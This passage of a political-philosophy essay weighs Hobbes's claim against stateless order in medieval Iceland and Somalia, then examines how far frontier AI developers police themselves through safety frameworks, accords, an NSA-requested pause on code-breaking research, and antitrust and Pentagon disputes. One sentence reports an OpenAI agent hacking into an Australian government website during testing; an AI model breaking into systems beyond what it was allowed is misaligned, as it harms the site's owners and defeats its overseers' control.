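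Even some of the farmers had little choice. The historian Orri Vésteinsson, whom Gogłoza cites, estimates that there were 2,500 farm leases in the twelfth century and thinks the tenants were not politically free "in anything but the most technical sense". Other historians think tenants were fewer and more independent. But a tenant who rented both land and livestock from a chieftain would have found it hard to leave him.

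These facts weaken the claim that competition restrained chieftains, since it protected only the people who could take their support to another chieftain. They don't show that a state would have treated poor Icelanders better, because medieval kings did not let farmhands choose their lords either.

### How violent was Iceland?

Friedman's estimate of violence covers the worst period, the civil wars of the thirteenth century. The sagas about those wars suggest that about 350 people died in battle or by execution between 1208 and 1260. In a population of about 70,000, that is roughly seven deaths a year, or one in 10,000 people a year, close to the murder rate in the United States when Friedman was writing.

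The estimate is probably too low. Saga writers cared about important men and their battles, and had little reason to record a farmhand who died in a brawl. An average over 52 years also hides days of heavy fighting, such as the battle of Haugsnes in 1246, where around a hundred men died. There is no usable count for the earlier, supposedly calmer centuries, because the sagas that describe them were written much later and are partly fiction.

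The comparison with modern America is also strange. Geloso and Leeson, in *Are Anarcho-Capitalists Insane?*, point out that Iceland was poor by modern standards but so was every other society in medieval Europe, so they compare it with European territories of the time that had governments. Violence needs the same kind of comparison, and Friedman's figure doesn't show whether an Icelander was in more danger than a Norwegian or an English peasant.

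### How the commonwealth ended

The system depended on farmers having several chieftains to choose from, but nobody was responsible for keeping the chieftaincies under separate owners. Rich families bought and inherited more of them. They also profited from the tithe, a church tax introduced around 1097, because much of it went to whoever owned the local church. By the early thirteenth century, about half a dozen families controlled most of the island. A farmer could no longer threaten to switch chieftains if all his neighbours followed the same family.

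From about 1220 these families fought open wars against each other. King Hákon of Norway made several leading chieftains his retainers, encouraged their rivalries and had one of them, the writer Snorri Sturluson, killed in 1241. The Icelanders accepted Norwegian rule and agreed to pay tax to the king. Sigurðsson's *The Role of Arbitration in the Settlement of Disputes in Iceland* dates the change to 1262–64.

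This seems to support Hobbes, since people without a common power fell into war and then submitted to a king in the hope of peace. Like California's prison gangs, each family ruled its own people with no authority above it.

But having a king did not prevent civil war in Norway, where people fought over the throne for most of the period from 1130 to 1240, while Iceland was mostly quieter. The commonwealth lasted more than 330 years, about 290 of them before the worst fighting began, and many kingdoms have done worse. Hákon also helped to cause the disorder that his rule ended.

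Iceland is therefore good evidence against the strong premise that there is no order at all without a sovereign. The way Iceland's order ended supports a more modest Hobbesian point. Private enforcement worked while power was spread widely, but the Icelanders had no means of stopping a few people from accumulating it. A state can also fail to stop this, but it can at least forbid one person from buying every court in a district.

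Iceland also had more public institutions than the word "stateless" suggests. Enforcement was private, but one body of law applied to farmers and chieftains across the whole island, and one assembly could change it.

### A hundred camels

Somalia had no such assembly when its government fell. Siad Barre had ruled as a military dictator since 1969, and his officials took land and water for his allies. Rebels from several clans drove him out in January 1991 but could not agree on a successor. War and famine followed, killing an estimated 240,000 to 300,000 people. United Nations troops tried to restore order and left in 1995. The fighting then died down in much of the country, although no side had won.

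Many Somalis relied on *xeer*, their unwritten customary law. Le Sage (2005), in *Stateless Justice in Somalia*, explains that each person belongs to a *diya* group, relatives who must jointly pay for any harm one of them does. The group normally owes 100 camels for killing a man and 50 for killing a woman. Of the 100, about a dozen go straight to the victim's household and two dozen to the closest relatives. The wider group receives the rest over time. *Xeer* also sets fixed payments for a dozen lesser degrees of physical harm, beginning with torn clothes.

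Elders usually hear the case under a tree. A side that rejects their decision can ask for "another tree", a new hearing before different elders, up to a total of three hearings. If the offender's group still won't pay, the victim's clan may kill the offender or a relative. Everyone in the group therefore has a reason to restrain a violent cousin. Powell, Ford and Nowrasteh (2008) add in *Somalia after state collapse* that a family can publicly disown a persistent troublemaker, who must then find another group to take him in or leave the clan.

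The state did not create this system. Barre's government outlawed collective payment in 1971, but gave up in 1974 because so many people resisted. It then began registering the elders' settlements and giving them legal force, much as a New York court confirms an arbitrator's award. That help ended in 1991, and elders went on settling cases without it. Comparing the periods before and after 1991 is useful but imperfect, because the government had never had much control over the nomads who used *xeer* most.

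The threat of revenge works best between clans of similar strength. Le Sage reports that a strong clan could ignore a ruling in favour of a weak one, and that minorities of Bantu and Arab origin fared badly. In one case a doctor in Mogadishu saved a woman's life by removing her womb. A court backed by her clan first cleared him, but the clan rejected the decision. The court summoned him again and fined him $2,000. He came from a weaker group and paid because he feared her clan's militia.

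The war also caused more deaths than the system could handle. Elders tried to offset the deaths on each side, so that if one clan had killed 75 men and the other 50, the first would pay for 25. Even so, some clans owed more than they could pay. *Xeer* was weakest in the towns, where people from many clans mixed and elders often knew nothing about the people whose cases they heard.

### Better off without Barre

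Leeson (2007), in *Better off stateless*, compared Somalia's last years under Barre, 1985–90, with 2000–05. Of 18 measures of development, 14 improved. Access to clean water stayed the same, while adult literacy and school enrolment got worse. Income per person fell from $836 to $600, but Leeson calls that result unclear because managers under Barre exaggerated output, and much of it was military equipment. These are some of the changes:

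| Measure | 1985–90 | 2000–05 |
|---|---|---|
| Life expectancy | 46 years | 48.5 years |
| Infant deaths per 1,000 births | 152 | 115 |
| Mothers' deaths per 100,000 births | 1,600 | 1,100 |
| People living on less than $1 a day | 60% | 43% |
| Telephones per 1,000 people | 1.9 | 14.9 |
| Adult literacy | 24% | 19% |

At least one of the 14 improvements is hard to believe. The share of babies with a low birth weight supposedly fell from 16 per cent to 0.3 per cent, but even the richest countries have rates of several per cent. Three of the other improvements are the spread of telephones, radios and televisions, which became more common almost everywhere.

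Powell and colleagues dealt with that problem by ranking Somalia among 42 sub-Saharan African countries. Between 1990 and 2005 it rose from 37th to 18th for life expectancy and from 29th to 8th for telephone lines. It fell from 32nd to 38th for infant mortality, and in 2005 it came last for measles immunisation. Its rank for life expectancy rose partly because AIDS killed many people elsewhere in Africa and relatively few in Somalia. But by these figures Somali life expectancy also rose by five years, and only three of the 42 countries gained as much.

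Leeson finds that infant mortality improved by 24 per cent, while Powell and colleagues find no improvement. They used different sources, and both warn that the data are poor, so it is unwise to rely on the exact number of measures that improved.

The bigger difficulty is that Barre's government was so bad that its removal might have helped whatever came next. Ethiopia also got rid of a brutal military regime in 1991 but replaced it with another government. By Leeson's own figures, Ethiopia improved more than Somalia on life expectancy, infant mortality and sanitation, and less only on access to water. Somalia did better than Kenya and Djibouti on most measures, but the Ethiopian figures suggest that much of Somalia's gain came from losing Barre and did not require losing the state as well.

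Leeson argues that Somalis were better off stateless than under the only kind of government they could realistically expect, which was another predatory one. That is enough to refute the idea that everyone under a sovereign is at least as well off as they would be without one. It doesn't amount to a case for anarchy, because he doesn't claim that statelessness is better than every possible government.

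Money from abroad complicates the comparison. Foreign aid fell from 58 per cent of national income in the mid-1980s to about 9 per cent, so Somalia improved with much less help from other governments. But Somalis abroad were sending home between $500 million and $1 billion a year. Leeson argues that the old regime had made such transfers difficult, so their growth was partly a benefit of its collapse. That may be true, but many of the senders earned their wages in countries with working governments.

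Leeson's choice of years matters too, because it leaves out 1991 and 1992, when hundreds of thousands died, and ends before the war that began in 2006. For the calmer period, Leeson reports that armed conflict caused about 4 per cent of deaths, roughly as many as childbirth. Someone deciding whether a society would be safe without a state would also have to count the first two years.

### Who kept order in Somalia

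Customary law could not restore order by itself. In *Somalia's 20-Year Experiment in Hybrid Governance*, Menkhaus (2012) credits local coalitions of elders, clerics, professionals, traders and women's market groups with restoring it. Businesspeople paid for courts and guards because they wanted safe streets. Some young gunmen who had robbed people at roadblocks took salaried jobs as local police. The results ranged from protection rackets to well-run towns with mayors.

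In northern Mogadishu, the warlord Ali Mahdi supported an Islamic court from 1994, partly to control his own former fighters. Le Sage writes that the court decided about 8,000 cases in two years and made the area safer. It also executed 11 people and ordered amputations for 30. The residents' security depended on Ali Mahdi's support for the court. In 1996 he began to fear its independence and had his militia break it up, after which street violence increased.

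Menkhaus's earlier article, *Governance without Government in Somalia* (2007), describes a shift "from warlord to landlord". People who had made money from the war acquired property and began to want order, though not necessarily a state. The UK government's *Somalia case study* gives a less flattering explanation: powerful businessmen wanted predictable security without a government strong enough to tax and regulate them.

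The most successful local orders came close to being states. Somaliland, in the north-west, declared independence in 1991 and built a parliament, courts and security forces. Leeson includes Somaliland and Puntland, in the north-east, in his figures for stateless Somalia, as do Powell and colleagues, because neither government had a monopoly on law and both collected little tax. Powell and colleagues note that the two governments spent 36 and 41 per cent of their budgets on security. Leeson concedes that the north may have done better than the south. If so, some of the gains attributed to anarchy came from places with the beginnings of a government.

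### What was missing, and who was safe

Neither society had a state that could supply the kinds of support behind the dealers and ranchers, though other people supplied some of them:

| Kind of support | Iceland before 1262 | Southern Somalia, 1995–2005 |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping the peace | No police. Kin and chieftains protected people | No national police. Clans, courts and warlords had militias |
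| Defining property | One public law for the island | Custom, with elders as witnesses to sales |
| Enforcing awards | The winner and his allies | *Diya* groups and court militias |
| Licensing | No state licences, but a limited number of chieftaincies | No national licences, though gunmen charged fees at roadblocks |
| Threatening to step in | No authority above the chieftains until Norway's king interfered | No national government, but foreign troops and local warlords |

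People's safety depended on who would fight for them. Somali herders with strong clans did fairly well. Cattle brokers, who guarantee that an animal isn't stolen and are liable if it is, charged the same fees in 1998 as in 1988, which suggests that theft had not increased. In a 1998 survey of 84 traders, only 13 per cent thought security was a bigger problem than in 1990. Farmers along the southern rivers, many of them from the Bantu minority, fared much worse. Rival warlords fought over their land and seized their property. But Barre's allies had also taken land from farmers like them, so the state had not protected them either.

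Leeson observes that Somalia was most violent when somebody was trying to establish a government, and takes this as a reason not to try. Hobbes could draw the opposite conclusion, because a society without a sovereign has nobody to stop ambitious people from trying to become one, and the attempt may be worse than either having a sovereign or having none. Iceland's leading families made the attempt slowly, by buying chieftaincies, while Somalia's factions made it immediately, with weapons left over from Barre's army.

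Somalia's calmer period lasted about eleven years. In 2006 a group of Islamic courts took over Mogadishu, and in December Ethiopia invaded to install a rival government. By 2008 the jihadist group al-Shabab controlled most of the south. Menkhaus writes that assassins then killed or drove out many of the elders and civic leaders who had maintained the local orders. Iceland's order lasted about thirty times as long, perhaps partly because it was hard for foreign rulers to send an army across the North Atlantic.

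## Frontier AI developers

Iceland and southern Somalia had no state that could compel everyone. Frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models of their time, are mostly American and operate under a very strong state. So far the American government has largely left them to restrain themselves. In September 2026, after meeting their executives, President Donald Trump told reporters that the companies understood "that they have to self-police". As with the diamond trade, what looks like private ordering may depend on the state, so the developers' promises need the same check of what the state supplies and whether they would hold without it.

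### What the companies have promised

The large American developers have each published a safety framework, a document that lists dangerous abilities a model might gain, such as helping someone build a biological weapon, and the safeguards the company will then apply. Anthropic published the first in 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed. The frameworks sometimes constrain what the companies release. In September 2026, OpenAI decided that its Astra model had reached a "critical" level of skill at cyberattacks. According to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026), OpenAI planned to release the model widely but to limit its strongest hacking abilities to trusted testers at first.

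However, a company that writes its own framework can also change it. In the first version of its framework, Anthropic promised to pause training if safeguards fell behind the models' abilities. In February 2026, as *Time* reported, Anthropic dropped that promise, partly because its rivals were not going to stop. OpenAI's 2025 framework lets the company relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. This resembles Chris's threat to stop cooperating if Pat cheats, except that Chris's retaliation hurts Pat, while a developer that lowers its safeguards mostly endangers the public.

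At a summit in Seoul in 2024, sixteen companies, including China's Zhipu AI, jointly promised to publish frameworks and not to build a model if they could not keep its risks within limits. Some missed the publication deadline and suffered no visible penalty. The Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, lets members share information about threats and weaknesses in their models, but it has no arbitrators like the Diamond Dealers Club's. Rivals have occasionally inspected each other. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's public models in the summer of 2025 (Bloomberg Law, *Rivals OpenAI, Anthropic Team Up for Research on AI Model Safety*, 2025), though neither could examine what the other had not released.

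On 29 September 2026, executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord with Trump at the White House. Each company promised internal controls, an independent outside auditor and a board committee to read the auditor's findings, according to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026). Trump called the accord "morally binding", which presumably means it is not legally enforceable.

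The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security followed on 9 November. Anadolu Ajansı's *Bazı ülkeler ve teknoloji şirketleri yapay zeka güvenliğine ilişkin bildiri imzaladı* (2026) lists the signers as six countries (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway), four non-profit groups and ten companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. The list does not include the United States, China, Google, Meta, xAI or any Chinese developer. Only Anthropic and OpenAI signed both documents. The signers promised ways to shut down their systems, but the French safety group CeSIA complained that the text lacks force, according to *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026).

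In November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had voluntarily delayed the main training run of its next model. Slashdot's *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model As Amodei Calls For Laws* (2026) gives the delay as at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and other safeguards. *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (AI Futures Project, December 2026) estimates that the delay would postpone dangerous AI abilities by a median of only two to three days, which suggests that one company can hold back for weeks and hardly slow the field.

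### What a company loses by breaking its word

The developers are close-knit in some ways. There are only a few of them, staff move between them, and Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI. Amodei (2026) thinks reputation greatly influences them. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* describes a "Race to the Top" in which good practices spread because recruits, customers and journalists reward them. Amodei asks people who join Anthropic because of a particular practice to tell the companies they turned down why. Once a few have done so, he writes, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice.

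Recruits who choose employers by their reputation for safety could plausibly influence companies' behavior, much as gossip does. But the evidence is the word of an executive whose strategy it supports, and recruits can only reward what they can see. A candidate can read a company's published framework but can't tell whether the company skipped a test on a model it uses only internally.

The developers also lack the diamond dealers' main sanction, which is to shun an offender. A dealer whom the others shun has few people left to trade with, but OpenAI can train a model without Anthropic's help. The suppliers of chips and computing power could refuse to sell to a reckless developer, much as De Beers could refuse to sell rough stones, but they would be turning away some of their biggest customers.

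Reputation also deters less when a developer expects it to matter only for a short time. Suppose a good reputation is worth $1 billion a year to a developer, and each year counts nine-tenths as much as the one before. Losing it for good costs 0.9 × $1 billion/0.1 = $9 billion, which is enough to deter a shortcut worth $5 billion. Now suppose the managers believe that the race to build superhuman AI will be over in two years and that nobody will care about reputations afterwards. They then value their reputation at only $0.9 billion + $0.81 billion = $1.71 billion, so they take the shortcut. Retiring diamond dealers stay honest to protect their children's good name, but there is no obvious equivalent for a company that expects to win everything or become irrelevant.

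### The law behind the promises

Ordinary law makes some of the voluntary arrangements possible. Anthropic has begun to admit embedded evaluators, outsiders with access much like an employee's. Letting them in would be far riskier if contract and trade-secret law did not stop them from selling what they saw. Securities law matters more as OpenAI and Anthropic prepare to sell shares to the public, because investors can sue over false statements in the offering documents. A company that hides a serious safety failure from investors could owe them damages.

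Consumer law can also help enforce a voluntary promise. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against deceptive business practices, and a company that publishes a safety policy and ignores it may be deceiving its customers. CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (October 2026) that the agency was investigating both companies and had reportedly asked for documents on incidents and safeguards. Unlike the diamond dealers' arbitrators, the FTC has the power to demand files from a hostile witness.

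Some of the promises are now legal duties. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework, follow it, and report serious incidents to the state. Because the company decides most of what the framework contains, the law puts public force behind a private decision, roughly as a New York court does when it enforces a diamond arbitrator's award. That force is modest, since the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation and these duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. A single fine is therefore at most 0.2 per cent of a year's revenue.

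The European Union's AI Act is stricter. Makers of the most powerful general-purpose models, European or not, must assess and reduce serious risks. These duties began in August 2025, and the Act's timetable gave the European Commission power to enforce them from August 2026, with fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

Frontier AI developers may face more law or less. In *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*, Bullis (2026) counted dozens of AI bills in September, some meant to regulate the industry and others to help it grow. *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (Roll Call, 2026) describes a June draft that would override state AI laws for three years, which could weaken SB 53.

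### The pause on code-breaking

Cryptography, the mathematics that keeps online data private, provides the best test so far of who restrains whom. In the summer of 2026, the companies were still publishing what their models found. Anthropic described new attacks on a proposed digital signature scheme and on a weakened version of AES, a widely used cipher. Neither attack affected systems in use, so publishing them did little harm and helped other researchers.

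Later discoveries were more alarming. While testing models they had not yet released, Anthropic and OpenAI independently discovered that some of the internet's cryptography was weaker than people had believed, and both told the government. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, writes that Google also reported unexpectedly fast progress, to a lesser extent. The companies had not cracked encryption, but they thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. The National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks codes for the American government and helps protect its secrets, was worried enough to ask for a pause.

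Whether the companies paused depends on whom one reads:

- A Reuters story, which appeared as The Jerusalem Post's *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work*, cites anonymous sources who say all three did. Anthropic had reportedly been in a holding pattern since October, and Google brought its work to a standstill in November.
- VandeHei writes that it is unclear whether every company agreed.
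- The joint statement that Anthropic (2026) published with OpenAI on 5 December mentions no pause. The two companies wrote that they had restricted access to the findings, tightened security and withheld their methods. They were also adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks.

These accounts can all be true, since a company can stop a line of research without announcing it. The joint statement also cites the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's warning that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from making the same discoveries. Endorsing that warning during a pause is odd unless the companies had agreed to the pause reluctantly or wanted it to be short.

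The companies deserve some of the credit. They tested their models before release, reported what they found and kept the details secret, apparently before anyone ordered them to. Cryptographers already had a custom of giving defenders time to fix a flaw before publishing it. Anthropic and OpenAI might have followed that custom without the NSA, but they would have had to decide separately when to stop looking, and each would have had reason to fear that the other was still looking.

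It is less clear what the NSA could have done if a company had refused. According to The Jerusalem Post, the agency is now considering rules that would require security clearances for sensitive work and give it a first look at important findings. Reuters could not establish whether these would be formal requirements or who would enforce them. In the 1990s the American government tried and eventually failed to control the use and export of strong encryption. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, nevertheless accepted the agency's authority, saying on a podcast that the government "correctly has decided they get to make" such decisions.

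The episode gives critics of private ordering a good example. Someone who read only the joint statement would see two responsible companies restraining themselves. They would not see the reported request from a spy agency, just as an observer of the earlier game would not see the court that deters cheating without hearing a case. VandeHei also reports that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows, and that the administration has "rejected or pulled back several models". If that is right, part of the apparent self-policing in the United States is closer to secret licensing. VandeHei gives no names or numbers, so outsiders cannot tell how large that part is.

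But a pause alone could not be enough, because two companies had found weaknesses separately and others could find the underlying flaws too. The longer-term remedy is to replace the vulnerable cryptography with newer standards that rest on different mathematics. Anthropic and OpenAI have brought their own switch forward by several years, to the first half of 2027. Switching requires much less trust than pausing, because an organisation that changes its own encryption gains some protection whatever its rivals do.

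### When the state gets in the way

The law can also discourage restraint. American antitrust law forbids competitors to agree to limit what they produce, and an agreement between AI companies to stop training larger models could look like such a limit. Safety is a difficult defence, because in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978) the Supreme Court rejected engineers' argument that bidding against each other on price would lead to dangerous buildings. It reasoned that antitrust law does not allow competitors to decide that competition itself is harmful.

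Judges have reason to be suspicious when competitors cooperate. In 1969 the Department of Justice accused the big American carmakers, which were supposedly cooperating on a public problem, of conspiring to delay devices that reduce pollution. The companies settled by agreeing to stop. AI companies could also agree to delay safety features, or use a "safety pause" to keep out a newcomer, much as established diamond dealers tried to drive out Rapaport.

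The antitrust risk depends on what the companies do. Sharing research on how to test a model is fairly safe, and a company can delay its own model whenever it likes. An agreement among rivals to wait for each other is much riskier, but it is the kind of promise that would solve their prisoner's dilemma. An official's request doesn't necessarily protect them. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil* (1940), the Supreme Court held that officials' knowledge of a price-fixing scheme did not make it legal when Congress had not approved it. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic would be safer if each had answered the NSA separately than if they had agreed among themselves to stop.

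The Pentagon has penalised a company's restraint more directly. Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use its model, Claude, for autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any such limits and designated the company a supply-chain risk. Anthropic's stand created an opening for its rival OpenAI, which quickly announced its own agreement with the Pentagon. Altman said that agreement contained similar limits.

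Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer (November 2026), in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*, explains that a federal appeals court upheld Anthropic's designation as a supply chain risk in September by two votes to one. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. A court in California had found a parallel designation unconstitutional retaliation for what the company had said, so the law is unsettled. But the appeals ruling is bad news for anyone who hopes that developers will police their customers, because a developer needs some control over a model to prevent misuse, and the court let the government treat that control as a threat.

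### The shadow of hierarchy

A government can put pressure on an industry without passing a law. In *Games Real Actors Play* (1997), the political scientist Fritz Scharpf describes negotiations in the "shadow of hierarchy", where the parties know that a higher authority could impose a decision. *The Shadow of Hierarchy and New Modes of Governance*, by Adrienne Héritier and Dirk Lehmkuhl (2008), applies the idea to industries that regulate themselves. Legislators threaten to pass an unwelcome law unless companies deal with a problem on their own. The threat works only if the companies believe it and would find the law worse than their own rules.

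The White House accord seems to be a case of informal order in the shadow of the state. Euronews' *AI executives sign accord to 'self-police' after White House meeting* (2026) describes heavy public and political pressure to regulate at the time. The week before, OpenAI had revealed that one of its AI agents had hacked into an Australian government website during testing. The accord contains a mild threat that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations". But the president who signed it was openly pleased with self-policing, so the companies had more to fear from Congress and the states than from him.

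A threat against a whole industry also leaves each company with a reason to shirk. Suppose voluntary safeguards cost each developer 10, a new law would cost each 40, and the law has an even chance of passing if they all ignore the problem. Each would then expect to lose 20, so they do better as a group to pay 10 and avoid the law. But if one developer skipping the safeguards raises the chance of a law by only ten percentage points, that developer saves 10 and expects to lose 0.1 × 40 = 4, so it lets the others pay for safety. In Shasta County, Caton avoided this problem by directing the threat at Ellis in particular. The FTC's subpoenas also name particular companies, which may make them more useful than a general warning from Congress.

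In *Governance without a State: Can It Work?*, Tanja Börzel and Thomas Risse (2010) ask what happens where the government is too weak to make such threats. Companies there have the least reason to supply private rules, even though people need them most. Börzel and Risse look for substitutes for the threats, such as pressure from foreign governments or a company's fear that disorder will ruin its own business. That fear might also apply to AI developers. A developer whose rival causes a catastrophe could lose its customers and its freedom to operate, though this gives it more reason to restrain the rival than itself.

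### Companies that ask for rules

In the simplest version of this theory, companies restrain themselves so that the government won't force them to. Amodei's essay is hard to reconcile with that, because in it he asks Congress for compulsory risk assessments, testing and audits, evaluators inside the companies, limits on using AI to build better AI, and a way to slow the most advanced development. Anthropic presents its own delay as a first step towards such a law, not as a reason to do without one.

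A developer that means to be cautious anyway should want a law that binds its rivals too, which makes the request less surprising. Suppose caution costs the developer 10, plus another 15 in lost business if its rivals are careless. Being cautious alone then costs 25, while a law that binds everyone costs 10. Maine's lobster fishers were in the same position when they asked the legislature to limit traps. Antitrust law gives developers another reason to ask for legislation, because American companies may generally lobby together for a restriction that they could not lawfully agree to among themselves.

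Critics suspect that Anthropic also has a commercial motive. *AI leaders beg* (Axios, December 2026) reports that Trump's adviser David Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that a company gets rules written for its own benefit. Large developers can afford auditors more easily than small ones can, so compulsory audits might protect Anthropic from competition. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports an unfriendly reception outside the company. In September, however, Altman, Elon Musk and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis had supported Amodei's call for a slowdown.

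The two motives can coexist, and Anthropic's six-week delay to its own training is only weak evidence of its sincerity, because so short a delay does little harm to a company that already sells strong models. The details of a law would be better evidence. A rule that applied only above a very high level of computing power would burden the leaders and leave small firms alone, while a licence for every developer would do the opposite.

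Companies that ask for a law are poor evidence that an industry can do without one. Amodei still believes in the Race to the Top and credits it with changing how rivals behave, but he no longer seems to think it is enough at the current pace of AI development.

### One government or two

American developers can at least ask for a law that would bind all of them. No legislature can pass one for both American and Chinese developers. The five kinds of state support look very different in the two cases:

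| Kind of support | Between two American developers | Between an American and a Chinese developer |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping the peace | The same police and courts can punish theft and sabotage | Either country can charge a foreign hacker but will rarely get to arrest one |
| Defining property | One federal law of trade secrets | Two legal systems, and stolen secrets are hard to recover |
| Enforcing contracts and awards | American courts | Courts in both countries can enforce ordinary commercial awards under a treaty, but probably not a promise to stop training |
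| Licensing | Federal agencies reportedly review unreleased models | Each government controls its own developers, and the United States restricts chip sales to China |
| Threatening to step in | Congress, the FTC and the NSA | No government over both, though the European Union can fine either for models sold in Europe |

The European Union comes closest to a shared authority. Like the wardens of the Champagne fairs, who could threaten to shut out London's merchants, it can make foreign developers choose between obeying its rules and losing a rich market. But that threat has little force against a developer that does not sell in Europe, and a military project might never offer its model to anyone.

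Chinese developers are also subject to a government that can compel them, probably with fewer legal obstacles than Washington faces. No power stands above the two governments, and in that respect they resemble Hobbes's kings more than his lawless individuals. This makes an agreement easier in one way, since each government could enforce it at home without winning over every company. Each would still need a way to check that the other was complying, and neither could take the other to court.

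Amodei welcomes the White House's early steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, and wants the two countries to coordinate on safety. He also wants to keep restricting China's access to chips, and rejects a general pause partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. So even an executive who has slowed his own company down makes his restraint depend on what happens in a country whose developers he can't inspect or punish.

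The NSA had the same difficulty in the autumn. It could ask three American companies to stop looking for weaknesses in encryption, but it had no way to ask Chinese developers to pause. VandeHei reports that intelligence officials feared China might steal the companies' work and build on it, and a Chinese developer might also find the weaknesses independently. The agency therefore told everyone in the United States to change their encryption quickly.

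## What the cases share and what they imply for controlling AI

American AI developers get more help from their government than most groups people cite against Hobbes. The table shows which of the five kinds of state support each group had. "Present" means that the state offered the help, whether or not anybody needed it. "Disputed" means that scholars disagree or the evidence is mixed.

| Case | Keeping the peace | Defining property | Enforcing awards | Licensing | Threat to step in | What the order protected |
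|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York diamond dealers | Present | Present | Present | Absent | Present | Debts and stones |
| Shasta ranchers | Present | Present | Present | Absent | Present | Grass, crops and fences |
| Maine lobster fishers | Present | Absent | Absent | Present | Present | Catches |
| Champagne merchants | Present | Disputed | Present | Present | Present | Debts |
| Maghribi traders | Present | Disputed | Disputed | Absent | Present | Goods in an agent's hands |
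| Vietnamese manufacturers | Present | Present | Absent | Present | Present | Trade credit |
| Whalers | Disputed | Absent | Disputed | Absent | Absent | Harpooned whales |
| Pirates | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Plunder and the crew's lives |
| California prison gangs | Disputed | Absent | Absent | Absent | Present | Drug debts and members' lives |
| Medieval Iceland | Absent | Disputed | Absent | Absent | Absent | Lives and farms |
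| Southern Somalia, 1995–2005 | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Lives and livestock |
| American AI developers | Present | Present | Disputed | Disputed | Present | Secrets and public safety |

A few of these marks need explaining. Maine's row covers the harbour territories, which the law mostly ignored, not the conservation rules that wardens enforced. California's prisons had guards, but inmates still got stabbed. As Leeson writes in Cato Unbound's *Anarchy Unbound* (2007), no government enforced pirates' agreements or punished thefts between them. Navies hunted pirates no matter how well the pirates ran their ships, so the threat of capture gave pirates no reason to run them better.

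### Courts are easier to do without than police

Like many of these groups, early stock markets managed without a court's help. The economist Edward Stringham, in Cato Unbound's *About this Issue*, describes brokers in seventeenth-century Amsterdam who agreed on a price for Dutch East India Company shares and delivered them later. The authorities outlawed many such deals and refused to enforce them. Brokers mostly kept their word anyway, because the others would boycott anyone who didn't. In eighteenth-century London, brokers wrote defaulters' names on a blackboard. These markets are better evidence than the diamond trade, since the brokers knew no judge would help them.

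Keeping the peace is different, because all the groups that relied mainly on gossip and refusal to deal had a state to protect them from violence, at least in their home port. Where the state didn't protect people, as in Iceland, Somalia and on pirate ships, the main penalties were killing, revenge and marooning. Mark Lutter argues in Cato Unbound (2015) that lessons from stock markets don't carry over to violence, because a broker can exclude a cheat by declining to trade, but without a state, excluding people may mean fighting them off. His example is San Francisco's private police, who serve their customers well but have never had the chance to rob them, because the city has its own police.

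James Hanley, in the same debate, explains why trade is easier to govern than crime. Traders deal with each other repeatedly, know each other's reputations and can avoid people they distrust, but a burglar's victim never agreed to deal with him and may not know who he is.

These orders also did much more for their members than for anyone else. The whalers' rules did nothing to save whales, and the pirates' articles didn't help the people chained aboard the *Porcupine*. Cowen and Sutter (1999) point out in *The Costs of Cooperation* that the conditions that help a group provide something useful for all its members can also support business cartels and racial discrimination.

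### The groups that nobody studied

Scholars noticed most of these groups because their order worked. A trading club that collapses within a year leaves few records and no arbitrators to interview. Suppose a hundred groups try to keep order without courts and ten succeed. If researchers write about eight of the successes and one of the failures, eight of the nine groups in the literature will be successes, although only one in ten groups succeeded.

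The strong premise fails despite this bias, because a single exception refutes it, however scholars found that exception. But anyone who wants AI developers to govern themselves needs to know how often such arrangements succeed, which can't be estimated from successes alone.

An order that never arose is hard to observe, but Lutter suggests an example from Nigeria. Banks in poor countries are reluctant to lend to new entrepreneurs, because the courts may not recover the money and nobody knows whether the borrower is reliable. The economist David McKenzie studied a competition that gave 729 randomly chosen Nigerian firms an average of $50,000. Three years later these firms had higher sales and profits, and their chance of employing at least ten people had risen by over 20 percentage points. Lutter asks why no private system had emerged to lend them the money. But the firms received grants,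 and a firm that grows on a grant might not have earned enough to repay the same sum with interest.

Conquest has also removed successful stateless societies from the record. Leeson and Stringham (2005), in *Is Government Inevitable?*, list African peoples who lived without a state before colonial rule, including over a million Tiv and perhaps 400,000 Nuer. Colonial powers ended their independence, but that doesn't show that they had been unable to live with each other.

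### What the state-background objection proves

The strong premise is about life without a state, so the success of a group with a state behind it can't refute it. This rules out the diamond dealers, the ranchers and the Vietnamese manufacturers as counterexamples. The premise still fails, because Iceland kept order for about three centuries with nobody able to compel everyone.

But the objection doesn't confirm the premise either, because dealers who are honest in a city with courts might have been honest without them. *Private Governance and the three biases of political philosophy* calls the habit of giving the state too much credit for cooperation "statism bias". Admirers of private order can just as easily make the opposite mistake and overlook what the state contributes, such as a land registry.

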